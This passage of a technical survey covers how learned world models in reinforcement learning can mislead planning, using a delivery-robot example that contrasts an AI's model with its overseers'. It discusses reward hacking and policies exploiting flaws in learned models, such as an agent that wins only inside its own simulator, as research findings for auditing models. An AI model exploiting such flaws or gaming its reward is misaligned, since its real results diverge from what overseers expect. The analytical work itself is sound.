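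| Training steps | 100,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Steps the model ran ahead in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of action sequences tested | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The error was the difference between the discounted rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions and the rewards the sequence earned. For the agent's own policy, it was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, even at horizons no longer than those used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

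He and colleagues tested every action sequence of the chosen length and found larger errors for less likely sequences in all three tasks and throughout training.

Unlikely sequences may include many that no sensible agent would try, so another test used policies from different stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies, so a planner using one would have had trouble identifying those policies as improvements. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

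The last test measured how much the model helped with planning. He et al. replaced the value estimates at the end of the search with simulated play in the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. They also compared MuZero's usual search, which favours actions with high probability under its learned policy, with a search that gave all actions equal preference.

Free search with the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The usual search improved on the learned policy by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

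The study covers only one algorithm, and its results may not apply to versions with additional training losses such as self-prediction. The results do show that training a model for value equivalence doesn't guarantee that the model will be value equivalent.

### Using an old model to judge a new policy

An average loss can hide a large error on actions that are rare in the data. Suppose the robot took the fast route on only one trip in 1,000. The AI's model has a squared gap of 19.36 on that trip and 0 on the others, so the average is about 0.019. Its square root is 0.14, well within the tolerance of 0.5. But under a new policy that always takes the fast route, the gap would be 4.4 on every trip.

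Farahmand's guarantee accounts for this by multiplying the model's error by a coverage factor. The factor depends on how often a policy takes each action in each state, divided by how often that state and action appear in the data. For a policy that always takes the fast route, this ratio is 1,000 on that route and 0 elsewhere. Its root mean square over the data is √1,000, or about 32, and multiplying this by the error of 0.14 gives the gap of about 4.4. If the data contain no fast trips, the factor is infinite and there is no guarantee.

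A subtler error can occur when the actions in the data depended on something the model leaves out. Suppose that partway along the fast route the robot can either continue or stop for cleaning, and that in the data it stopped whenever there was a spill. Every recorded trip on which it continued then ended well, so a model that takes only the actions as input gives "fast, then continue" a value of 10. A new policy that always continues would also continue after a spill, so with a spill rate of 5% and the usual penalty, its value is only 4.5.

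*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this bias in MuZero-style models. A model can correct the bias by including the missing information, here whether there has been a spill, and averaging over it before choosing the next action. MuZero still did surprisingly well on the paper's random test problems, partly because its estimate for the first action was correct and kept the search away from bad branches.

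*Minimax Model Learning* (2021) offers a loss for evaluating one policy with data from another, and reports better results than earlier model-based methods. The general problem remains open. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that training a model only on value targets does not push it to stay accurate once the policy changes, and that calibration does not solve this problem.

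Before using an old model to judge a new policy, one should therefore count how often the data include the actions the policy would take, in the states where it would take them. The loss should be computed from those records alone. If there are only a few, a low loss is weak evidence. At a spill rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 fast trips include no spill, in which case the AI's model would look better than the correct one.

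## Locating the parts of a prediction that a decision depends on

A value-aware loss sums up a model's errors in one number. To correct a model whose loss is too high, we need to know which part of the prediction is wrong. In the delivery example, only the lamp or the spill can be wrong, but a realistic model may have hundreds of variables, and the error that matters may affect only one of them or occur at only one moment.

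In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang study this problem in their small grid with a key and a locked door. The grid is simple enough that they can calculate exactly which variables matter and choose where a model's errors fall.

### Relevance weights and relevant error

A wall with a single door divides the grid in two. The agent and the key start at random places on one side. The agent earns its only reward by fetching the key, opening the door and reaching a goal on the other side within 60 steps. The best policy takes 11 to 13 steps.

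To find out how much a variable matters, one changes it, leaves the others alone and sees how much the best achievable value changes. The *relevance weight* of variable j is

wⱼ = average over states of |V*(state with variable j changed) − V*(state)|

Wang and colleagues computed V* exactly, averaged the changes over 3,000 sampled states and scaled the weights to add up to 1.

| Variable | Relevance weight |
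|---|---|
| Agent's horizontal and vertical position | 0.29 and 0.21 |
| Key's horizontal and vertical position | 0.15 and 0.11 |
| Whether the agent is carrying the key | 0.15 |
| Whether the door is open | 0.10 |
| A colour that stays fixed during each episode | 0 |
| A bit that flips at every step | 0 |
| Positions of two objects that move at random | 0 |

*Decision-relevant prediction error*, or relevant error for short, applies these weights to a model's mistakes. The model and the real environment start in the same state and receive the same actions, and the model runs on its own predictions for ten steps. Then

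relevant error = average over starts and steps of Σⱼ wⱼ (predicted j − true j)²

If all 12 variables have equal weight, this is the total error. A cruder version of relevant error gives equal weight to the relevant variables and none to the others.

In the delivery example, a spill changes the payoff by 110 and the lamp doesn't affect it, so the spill gets a weight of 1 and the lamp a weight of 0. The squared difference between the two models' probabilities is 0.0016 for the spill and 0.16 for the lamp. The total error is the average of these, 0.0808, and the relevant error is 0.0016.

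Relevant error does not show whether a disagreement changes the choice. Spill rates of 5% and 15% have a relevant error of 0.01, about six times as large, but both rates lead to choosing the slow route.

### Moving the error while holding its total fixed

Wang and colleagues made 48 artificial models by adding random noise to every step predicted by the true rules of the grid. They used eight noise levels for the relevant variables and six for the irrelevant ones, which let them shift error between the groups while keeping the total about the same. A planner searched four steps ahead in each model, took the first action of the best plan and then planned again from the real state. The planner made 300 attempts with each model.

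| Model | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The last two models are within 1% of each other in total error but 60 percentage points apart in success.

Over all 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for relevant error, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. Adding seven models trained on data changed these correlations to −0.25 and −0.84. Among 77 pairs of artificial models whose total errors were within 10% of each other, the difference in relevant error accounted for almost all of the difference in success, with a correlation of 0.97.

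Part of this result follows from the setup. The planner reads only the six relevant variables of a predicted state, so noise on the other six can't change its choices. Wang and colleagues accept that, by definition, decisions depend on decision-relevant variables. Their experiment adds a measure of how poor a guide total error can be. A planner that works from images may also use features that are only correlated with the relevant ones, and errors in those features can then worsen its choices. Before marking a variable as irrelevant, one should check that the planner doesn't use it.

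The exact weights didn't matter much. In a subset of 24 models, the crude version with equal weights did as well as the exact one, at −0.99. Another alternative, the squared error in the exact value of the predicted state, reached −0.98 over the 48 models, but it requires knowing V* and doesn't show which variable the error comes from.

Success stayed at 97% up to a noise level of 0.1 cells per step, then fell to 85% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.35. The planner rounds each position to the nearest cell, so an error of less than half a cell has no effect.

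### Changing the planning depth or the task

Noise builds up over the steps that a planner simulates. With noise of 0.2 cells per step, a predicted coordinate is more than half a cell off about 1% of the time after one step and about 21% of the time after four. Wang and colleagues tested planners that looked one, two and four steps ahead. Irrelevant noise was harmless at every depth, but relevant noise did more damage the further ahead the planner looked. A model that is good enough for a planner that looks one step ahead may therefore be inadequate for one that looks further.

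To see what happens when the task changes, they added a second goal. The colour, previously irrelevant, now determined which goal gave a reward, and the other goal became a hazard with a reward of −1. They then compared a model with noise on the colour to one with noise on the flipping bit.

| Noise on | Total error | Success, original task | Success, two-goal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.310 | 97% | 82% |
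| Flipping bit | 0.333 | 97% | 97% |

The model with the lower total error did worse on the new task. Of its 240 attempts, 35 ended in the hazard and 8 ran out of time. The models had tied on the original task, so this result reversed the order expected from total error, although the paper describes it as a reversal of the models' ranking. Relevant error, recomputed for the new task, was 0.214 for the model that did worse and 0 for the other.

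### When nobody knows the weights

These results rely on weights calculated from the true rules of the grid. Wang and colleagues also tried, and failed, to estimate the weights from data by fitting a value function to a learned model and changing one variable at a time. The estimates put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and across the six relevant variables, the estimated weights had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true weights. Relevant error calculated from these estimates predicted success no better than total error did.

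Estimated relevance has worked better elsewhere, within limits. The VaGraM loss weights each variable's error by the slope of the learned value function with respect to that variable. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) tested it on a simulated one-legged robot whose observations included extra variables irrelevant to hopping. With 15 such variables, the robot did much better with a VaGraM-trained model than with one trained by maximum likelihood. With 20, neither method consistently kept it upright, because the value function no longer separated the relevant variables from the others.

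The alternative is to list the relevant variables by hand, which can also go wrong. When Wang and colleagues added only the fixed colour to the list, the correlation with success weakened from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out three of the six relevant variables made no difference, but only because all six had the same level of artificial noise, so any of them could represent the rest. A real model may be wrong about only one variable. In the delivery example, leaving the spill off the list would remove the dangerous disagreement from the measure entirely. Where safety is at stake, it is better to examine doubtful variables separately than to drop them.

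### Failures that averages hide

Relevant error failed the test on the seven models trained on data, which is a harder test than the one on the artificial models. The seven were neural networks that differed in how much training data they had and which errors their training emphasised.

| Training | Recorded steps | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant variables only | 20,000 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
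| Extra weight on relevant variables | 20,000 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Extra weight on key and door events | 20,000 | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Equal weights | 20,000 | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Less weight on relevant variables | 20,000 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 40% |
| Equal weights | 4,000 | 0.187 | 0.125 | 47% |
| Equal weights | 12,000 | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |

Total error and relevant error ranked these seven models identically, so relevant error added nothing. Both had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so higher error went, if anything, with more success. Seven models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but the −0.84 correlation over all 55 models clearly comes from the artificial ones.

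The model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to drift. The model's training ignored the irrelevant variables, so when it ran on its own predictions, it soon reached states unlike any in its training data. The measured error did not reveal the problem because it averages over the actions in the test data, and the planner tries other actions.

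Another network learned from 12,000 steps of random movement, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average squared error for the carrying flag was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on a mixture of expert and random movement. But when the agent picked up the key, which should change the flag to 1, the network trained only on random movement predicted 0.19. The door opens only if the flag is above 0.5, so the door stayed locked in the predicted outcome of every plan. The agent wandered on the wrong side of the wall and failed every time.

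The comparison is imperfect because the failing network was also smaller, and the planner used it without added noise. The other learned models needed that noise because their errors repeated from step to step instead of averaging out, and without it the agent went in circles. Still, the planner can't find a route through the door using a model that never predicts the key being picked up, and none of the averages in the model's error profile show this problem.

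### Auditing critical events

Suppose the floor is wet on one trip in ten, half of the fast trips over a wet floor end in a spill, and no trips over a dry floor do. A model that predicts a 5% spill rate for every fast trip is right on average. A robot using it always takes the slow route, for a value of 8. A robot that checked the floor first could take the fast route when it was dry and the slow route when it was wet, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. Measuring spill rates separately for dry and wet floors would show that the model is wrong by 5 percentage points on a dry floor and by 45 on a wet one.

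This suggests the following procedure for comparing two models, adapted from the recommendations of Wang and colleagues:

1. Fix the task, the payoffs and how far ahead the planner looks.
2. Run both models from the same starting states with the same actions, including actions that the planner would choose.
3. Record the squared difference for each variable separately. This is the *error profile*.
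4. List the events that open or close an option, such as picking up a key or finding a wet floor, and measure the difference at those moments alone.
5. Repeat for every other task and planning depth that the models will be used for.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the fourth step can reveal. It used a video model to replay 50 recorded attempts by a real robot to handle objects, and checked whether the model predicted the right outcome. It compared a version of the model trained further on expert demonstrations with one also trained on the robot's own attempts, including failures.

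| Further training | Real successes predicted correctly | Real failures predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 9 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 19 of 20 |

The first version predicted success for 11 of the 20 real failures. Someone who tested it only on successes would have preferred it.

A list of events will miss any that nobody thought of, so it helps to search for bad predictions as well. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search a task's possible starting situations for the ones where a model's predictions are worst. In a block-pushing task with 12,016 starting situations, a random search limited to 64 tries found a severe failure in 10.9% of runs, while their method found one in 54.7%. A standard search method found one in 40.6% of runs, and the difference between that result and theirs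 could be due to chance.

Any such search favours extreme results, some of which are flukes, so Shi and colleagues retest what they find with new random seeds and in neighbouring situations. Neighbours of the worst cases had about twice the error of neighbours of middling ones, so the worst cases were real weak spots. In another task, they found a model that missed the transition through an opening in a wall, much like the network that never learned about the key. The search finds large prediction errors whether or not they affect a decision, so each one still needs to be checked against the payoffs.

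### Where larger models go wrong

Wang and colleagues tested relevant error only in their 12-variable grid, with a planner that knew the exact value of every state. Their results don't show that the measure would work for a model that predicts images, which has no ready list of variables to weight. Studies of larger models do support the broader point that errors cluster in particular places and that average accuracy can hide them.

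In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks. Its errors were concentrated in situations rare in the training data. Sometimes it represented the scene incorrectly, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze it had seen in training. At other times its predictions did not reflect the agent's action, or they included impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

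They also found warning signs that one can compute without knowing what really happens next. One is how much the model's predictions vary across random seeds. Each sign had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual error, so they could help choose which situations to audit.

Hansen and Wang then adapted the model to ten new tasks, using 50 recordings per task from various sources. The table gives the accuracy of the model's predictions, measured as the improvement in decibels over repeating the last frame, and the score of a planner that used the model.

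| Source of recordings | Prediction accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.66 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | 2.84 | 0.362 |
| Exploration guided by a warning sign | 3.00 | 0.325 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 0.362 |

Training on random recordings and training on expert recordings led to almost the same prediction accuracy but very different planning scores. Training on human play gave much better predictions than training on expert recordings, but no better planning. When the test used only expert recordings, the accuracy gap between random and expert training data widened from 0.18 to 0.90. This makes sense if planning depends mostly on the situations that competent behaviour leads to. The planning scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little.

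Another way to find the error that affects a decision is to compare the model's errors across actions. If the AI's model overvalued both delivery routes by 4.4, its choice would still be right, but overvaluing only the fast route changes the choice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) splits a model's error into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part that differs between them. In six test settings, correcting only the part that differs improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

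For robots that handle objects, *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that predicted scenes are usually stable until the robot touches something, after which the object may change shape or fall apart. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) attributes these failures to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations and to an overall loss that gives little weight to the small area where the gripper meets the object.

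The resulting errors tend to be optimistic. *PlayWorld* (2026) tested models on more than 500 clips of robots handling objects, and the comparison models' most common failure was showing a success that had not happened. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton but the model shows a clean lift, with no visual flaw to reveal the error.

Models also underestimate how much a small change to a scene can reduce a policy's success rate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found small changes, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator, then made the same changes in seven learned world models. In one of their two sets of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in the success rate. Even the model that best tracked the policies' overall success rates was poor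 at predicting the stage at which each policy would fail.

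## Checking whether two models rank policies in the same order

Choosing between two policies requires knowing which is better, but not how good either one is. Errors that affect both policies equally therefore cancel.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, turn this cancellation into a bound. Suppose the model's one-step errors follow a common pattern c, to within ε₁ for the first policy and ε₂ for the second. Then

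error in the difference ≤ [ε₁ + ε₂ + (range of c) × (distance between the policies' visits)] / (1−γ)

The last distance is the total variation between the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit. If a model undervalues every step by between 1.9 and 2.1, the common pattern is a constant 2, whose range is zero. With γ = 0.9, the error in the difference between the two policies' values is at most 2. The simulation lemma bounds each policy's error separately, and adding those two bounds would give 42.

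### Model exploitation

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues define safety for world models in terms of order alone. Let V(π) be the value of policy π from the start in one model, and Ṽ(π) its value in the other. The two models are *exploitable* for a list of policies if the list contains some π and π′ with

V(π) > V(π′) and Ṽ(π′) > Ṽ(π)

In the delivery example, the fast route is better by 0.9 in the AI's model and the slow route is better by 3.5 in the overseers' model, so the pair is exploitable. A pair is exploitable whenever the better policy in one model is the worse one in the other, even if nobody is trying to exploit the difference.

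A model is *trivial* for a list of policies if it gives every policy on the list the same value. Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order, even if they assign different values. This is a weaker condition than value equivalence. Models with spill rates of 2% and 5% meet it for the two routes.

### Why nearly every pair of models is exploitable

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that two models are always exploitable if neither is trivial, they are not equivalent, and the set of policies contains an open set. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all policies close enough to that one. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. The argument runs as follows:

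1. Describe a policy by its action probabilities in each state. In each model, the policy's value is then a smooth function of these numbers, namely a ratio of two polynomials.
2. At each policy in the open set, find the change in probabilities that raises the value fastest in each model. This direction is the gradient. Because neither model is trivial, the gradients are not zero everywhere.
3. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, there is a change that raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. A small step in that direction and a small step back give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders.
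4. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, they must do so for every policy that gives each action a positive probability, because such functions can't match in one region and diverge in another.
5. Any change that raises the value in one model then raises it in the other, so the models rank all policies in the same order. That makes them equivalent, which the theorem rules out.

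For a single delivery, the policy is one number q, the probability of taking the fast route. Its value is 8 + 0.9q in the AI's model and 8 − 3.5q in the overseers' model, so the gradients point in opposite directions. If the spill rate in the AI's model were 2%, the policy's value in that model would be 8 − 0.2q. Both values would then fall as q rises, so the models would rank all mixtures of the two routes in the same order.

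With more than one choice to make, that kind of agreement is fragile. Suppose the robot makes one delivery in the north wing and one in the south wing, with these differences in value between the fast and slow routes:

| Wing | Spill rate (AI, overseers) | Fast minus slow, AI's model | Fast minus slow, overseers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2%, 5% | −0.2 | −3.5 |
| South | 3%, 6% | −1.3 | −4.6 |

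The AI and its overseers would both take the slow route in both wings, but their models rank some other policies in opposite orders. For example, one policy always takes the fast route in the north, and another takes it half the time in the south, with each taking the slow route otherwise. The first loses 0.2 in the AI's model and 3.5 in the overseers', while the second loses 0.65 and 2.3. The first is therefore better by 0.45 in the AI's model and worse by 1.2 in the overseers'. To rule out such reversals, the ratio between the losses from taking the fast route in the north and in the south would have to be exactly the same in both models.

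This inversion does no harm if the robot follows the best policy, which is the same in both models. The theorem proves that an inversion exists, but not that it is large or common, or that anyone searching for a good policy would encounter it. During a search, a small step along the AI's gradient also improves the policy in the overseers' model if the two models' gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. They are less than 30 degrees apart in the example with two wings and 180 degrees apart in the original disagreement.

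Inversions remain even if we keep only good policies. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies within some margin of the best, however small the margin, and for policies that are almost deterministic. With a margin of 0.1, the values of any two policies in the set differ by at most 0.1 in the model used to select them, but they may differ by much more in the other model.

### Reward hacking

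*Reward hacking* is the same problem for reward functions instead of world models. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. They proved that hackability is unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open set. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recover that result from their own theorem, since their argument uses only the shape of the value functions.

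A wrong world model can have the same effect as a wrong reward. Suppose the true spill rate is 5%, and the AI's model gives the fast route a value of 8.9. An agent with the correct spill rate would get the same value if it scored a spill at −12 instead of −100, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 12 = 8.9. Someone who sees only that the AI chose the fast route can't tell whether its world model or its reward is wrong.

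More generally, for any exploitable pair of models, there is a second reward function that reverses the order of the same two policies within one of the models. It rewards whatever the lower-ranked policy does more often than the other. The converse is false. If the robot's reward depends only on its route and not on whether it spills anything, changing the reward function can reverse the ranking of two routes, but changing the spill rate can't.

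### Finite lists of policies

Skalse and colleagues showed that for almost any finite list of policies and a given reward function, there is a second reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. The two rankings can differ only in which policies they treat as tied.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that world models have no such guarantee. Their counterexample has two states, and the agent earns 1 whenever it takes the correct action for its current state. The three policies are to always act correctly, to always act wrongly, and to always take the first action, which is correct in only one of the states. Whatever the transition probabilities are, always acting correctly earns the maximum, always acting wrongly earns nothing, and always taking the first action earns something in between. The three policies therefore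 have the same order under every world model, so all the models are equivalent.

The counterexample is less worrying because no pair of models is exploitable on this list either. It shows that the guarantee fails, but not that inversions are inevitable on finite lists. Nobody has found general conditions under which a finite list allows two models to differ without an inversion. If both models are known and the list is short, one can compute every policy's value in both and look for inversions, though the list may still be too narrow.

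### Tolerances and the safe horizon

An inversion may be tiny, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if some policy π is better than another policy π′ by more than ε in one model and worse by more than ε in the other. The two models in the delivery example are ε-exploitable for any ε below 0.9.

Suppose such an inversion exists. Adding the two differences gives a total of more than 2ε, and this total can come only from the gaps between the models' values for π and for π′. At least one of those gaps must therefore exceed ε. The tight form of the simulation lemma limits every gap, so if that limit is at most ε, there can be no such inversion. Solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

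H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

As in the simulation lemma, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions. If 1/(1−γ) is at most H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. When the tolerance ε is 1, H is 1 + 1/√δ.

| δ | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
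| 0.04 | 2.2 | 6 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 105.6 |

When the models are four times as close, the horizon less than doubles. Planning with an effective horizon of 100 at a tolerance of 1 would require models within about 0.01 percentage points of each other everywhere. The quick estimate √(ε/δ) is never too high, and gives 5 and 10 instead of 6 and 11. If rewards have a different range, one first divides the tolerance by that range.

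Some pairs of models reach the limit. One example is the job that pays 1 per trip until the first spill, with the robot choosing between routes A and B. In the first model, the robot never spills on A and spills on 4% of trips on B. In the second, the rates are swapped. At an effective horizon of 6, the safe route is worth 6 and the risky one 5, so switching from the first model to the second lowers A's value by exactly 1 and raises B's by exactly 1.

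Most pairs stay well below the limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the tolerance up to which pairs of three-state models were exploitable at γ = 0.9, using policies with the same action probabilities in every state. One pair with δ = 0.81 was exploitable only up to 0.66, against a limit of 8.79, while another with δ = 0.64 was exploitable up to 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. The pair with the smaller δ had the larger inversion, so δ is a poor guide to the size of an inversion even though it sets an upper limit.

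This definition can miss an inversion that causes a large loss under one model, as the delivery example shows at a tolerance of 1. Entering ε/2 instead of ε in the formula rules out a loss of more than ε in either model, however small the advantage in the other. For a loss of 1, this reduces the safe horizon from 6 to 4.3 at δ = 0.04 and from 11 to 7.8 at δ = 0.01.

### Measures of agreement

When the models are too large for these calculations, one can run a set of policies in both and compare the results. Usually one of the two "models" is the real world, and each policy's score is the share of its attempts that succeed. The common measures differ in which errors they penalize most.

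*Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. *Spearman* and *Kendall correlations* use only the ranks. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) finds, for each policy, the worst mistake the model makes in comparing it with another, measured by the real difference between the two. It then averages over the n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the model orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

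where Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. Zero is a perfect score. Here are two imaginary models of three policies:

| | Real success | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy B | 75% | 55% | 20% |
| Policy C | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| MMRV | | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Loss from picking the top policy | | 5 points | 0 |

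Model 1 scores much better on Pearson correlation and MMRV, but only Model 2 ranks the best policy first. If the goal is to pick one policy, the loss in the last row is the figure to report.

MMRV also depends on which model supplies the "real" scores. When computed with values instead of success rates, MMRV for the delivery example is 3.5 if the overseers' model is right and 0.9 if the AI's is. Papers also differ in how they compute it. The version in Yu and colleagues measures violations in ranks instead of success rates, which would give a score of 0.33 to both models described above.

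### Robot policies in video world models

Several groups have tested whether a video model can stand in for a real robot. In these *closed-loop* tests, the policy chooses an action based on each frame it sees, and the video model predicts the next frame. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that the same policy may take different actions in different world models because each model generates different frames.

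In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot. They ran eight versions of a policy in the simulator on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. Its success rates were lower than the real ones, but the two had a strong linear relationship. The full study used more than 1,600 real trials.

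The team then tested unfamiliar conditions by editing the first image to change the background, add a small or large toy, or replace the object to be handled. For the best policy, the simulator ranked the four changes by difficulty with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Policies were hardest to compare on new objects, because every policy did badly there.

They also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop that had scissors on it. Both also occurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real hazards, but it doesn't show how many it misses. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and the model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

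WorldGym is a video model built for the same purpose. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge whether each generated attempt succeeded. They found that WorldGym preserved the relative ranking of policies from a conventional simulator. A later version, *WorldGym*, reports that success rates also correlate highly with those of real robots. Papernotes' summary of that version, also titled *WorldGym*, gives a Pearson correlation of 0.78.

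The closest agreement comes from a system called WorldArena. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* tested eight policies over 4,188 simulated runs and compared the results with a leaderboard based on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation 0.970. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.976, so 0.970 is close to the best possible imperfect result.

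Small sets of policies make all these figures uncertain, especially when the policies are similar. A success rate near 50% measured over 80 real trials has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so the real ranking of two policies a few points apart is also uncertain. Policies that range from very weak to very strong are easier to rank, but they are a less informative test of the close comparisons that developers often need to make.

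An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *WorldArena* (2026), tested 14 models on 16 measures of video quality and on how well they worked for generating training data, evaluating policies and planning actions. Models with high visual quality did not reliably do well in those uses. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found, using over 324,000 runs, that how reliably a world model evaluates policies depends on its training data, its memory and how it represents actions, among other things.

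*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether world models help an agent make decisions. At each step, the agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent carries out the plan it judges best from the videos. When the task was to identify a partly hidden object, the agent's accuracy rose from 50.3% without a world model to 64.8% with the best one. In 144 navigation episodes, the agent succeeded 51 times without a world model, 58 times with a video generator of 1.5 billion parameters, and 52 times with one of 13 billion. Across the benchmark, how well a model followed the agent's actions mattered more to the agent's success than how good its videos looked.

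### When optimization breaks the agreement

All the ranking tests above use policies that existed before the test. Once someone searches for a policy that scores well in the model, agreement on the old policies may be only weak evidence that the model ranks the new one correctly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

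Quevedo and colleagues found the kind of error that would cause this. WorldGym undervalued actions like those of the policy that supplied its training data and overvalued unfamiliar ones. Suppose two familiar policies succeed 70% and 60% of the time, and the model predicts 60% and 50%, which ranks them correctly. A search might then find a third policy that relies on unfamiliar actions and succeeds 40% of the time. If the model predicts 75% for it, the search would choose this policy even though it is the worst of the three.

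*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case. An agent trained to play a game inside a learned model of it found a way of moving that put out the enemies' fireballs after they had been fired, which worked only in the model. Making the model's predictions more random reduced such exploits but also made the model somewhat less realistic.

Even without unfamiliar actions, choosing the highest of many predictions favours policies that the model overvalues. This is the *optimizer's curse*. If all the policies are equally good and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 predictions is too high by 1.5 on average, and the highest of 100 by 2.5.

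Ariq and Ahmad looked for both effects in two simulated tasks, running and walking. For each task, they used a learned model to rank 45 policies from three learning algorithms at different stages of training. The Kendall correlation with the true ranking was 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking, so the model put about 2% and 10% of pairs in the wrong order. In the walking task, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 increased the regret from choosing the policy the model ranked highest from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. In the running task, regret was tiny and fell further as candidates were added.

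They then trained ten policies from each task for 500 more steps, using only the learned model. The real return fell by an average of 22 in the running task, where the original policies' returns had ranged from 40 to 116, and by 29 in the walking task, where they had ranged from 24 to 171. The reported rates of inversion were 30% and 20%. Surprisingly, the return predicted by the model did not rise on average, so checking only for suspiciously high predictions would have missed the decline. The experiment shows that a model can rank policies well and still make them worse when they are trained on it, but two tasks with ten policies each are too few to show how often this happens.

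The exploitability gap, the optimized policy's predicted value minus its real value, measures this kind of failure directly. A second measure, *optimization lift*, is the optimized policy's real value minus the starting policy's real value. Suppose the AI's model leads the robot to switch from "always slow" to "always fast". The predicted improvement is 0.9, but if the overseers are right, the lift is −3.5. Both measures are worth reporting because the optimized policy can be better than the starting policy in reality and still fall far short of its predicted value.

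Some recent work tests policies after training them in a world model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained robot policies inside WorldGym and tested them on real robot arms, and *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains policies in each learned model before testing them in a trusted simulator. But such tests usually report only the final success rate, which also depends on the training method and the reward model. In their survey, Yu and colleagues found about a dozen works that reported how well their model ranked fixed policies, but essentially none that reported an exploitability gap. They counted the measures recorded in their own tables and did not audit every appendix, so they may have missed a few cases.

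*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) draws the practical distinction: a model that a policy can exploit may still be useful for ranking policies over short horizons, but unsafe for training them unsupervised. A check on two models should therefore include optimized policies:

1. List policies of varied quality, including any that either side might want to use.
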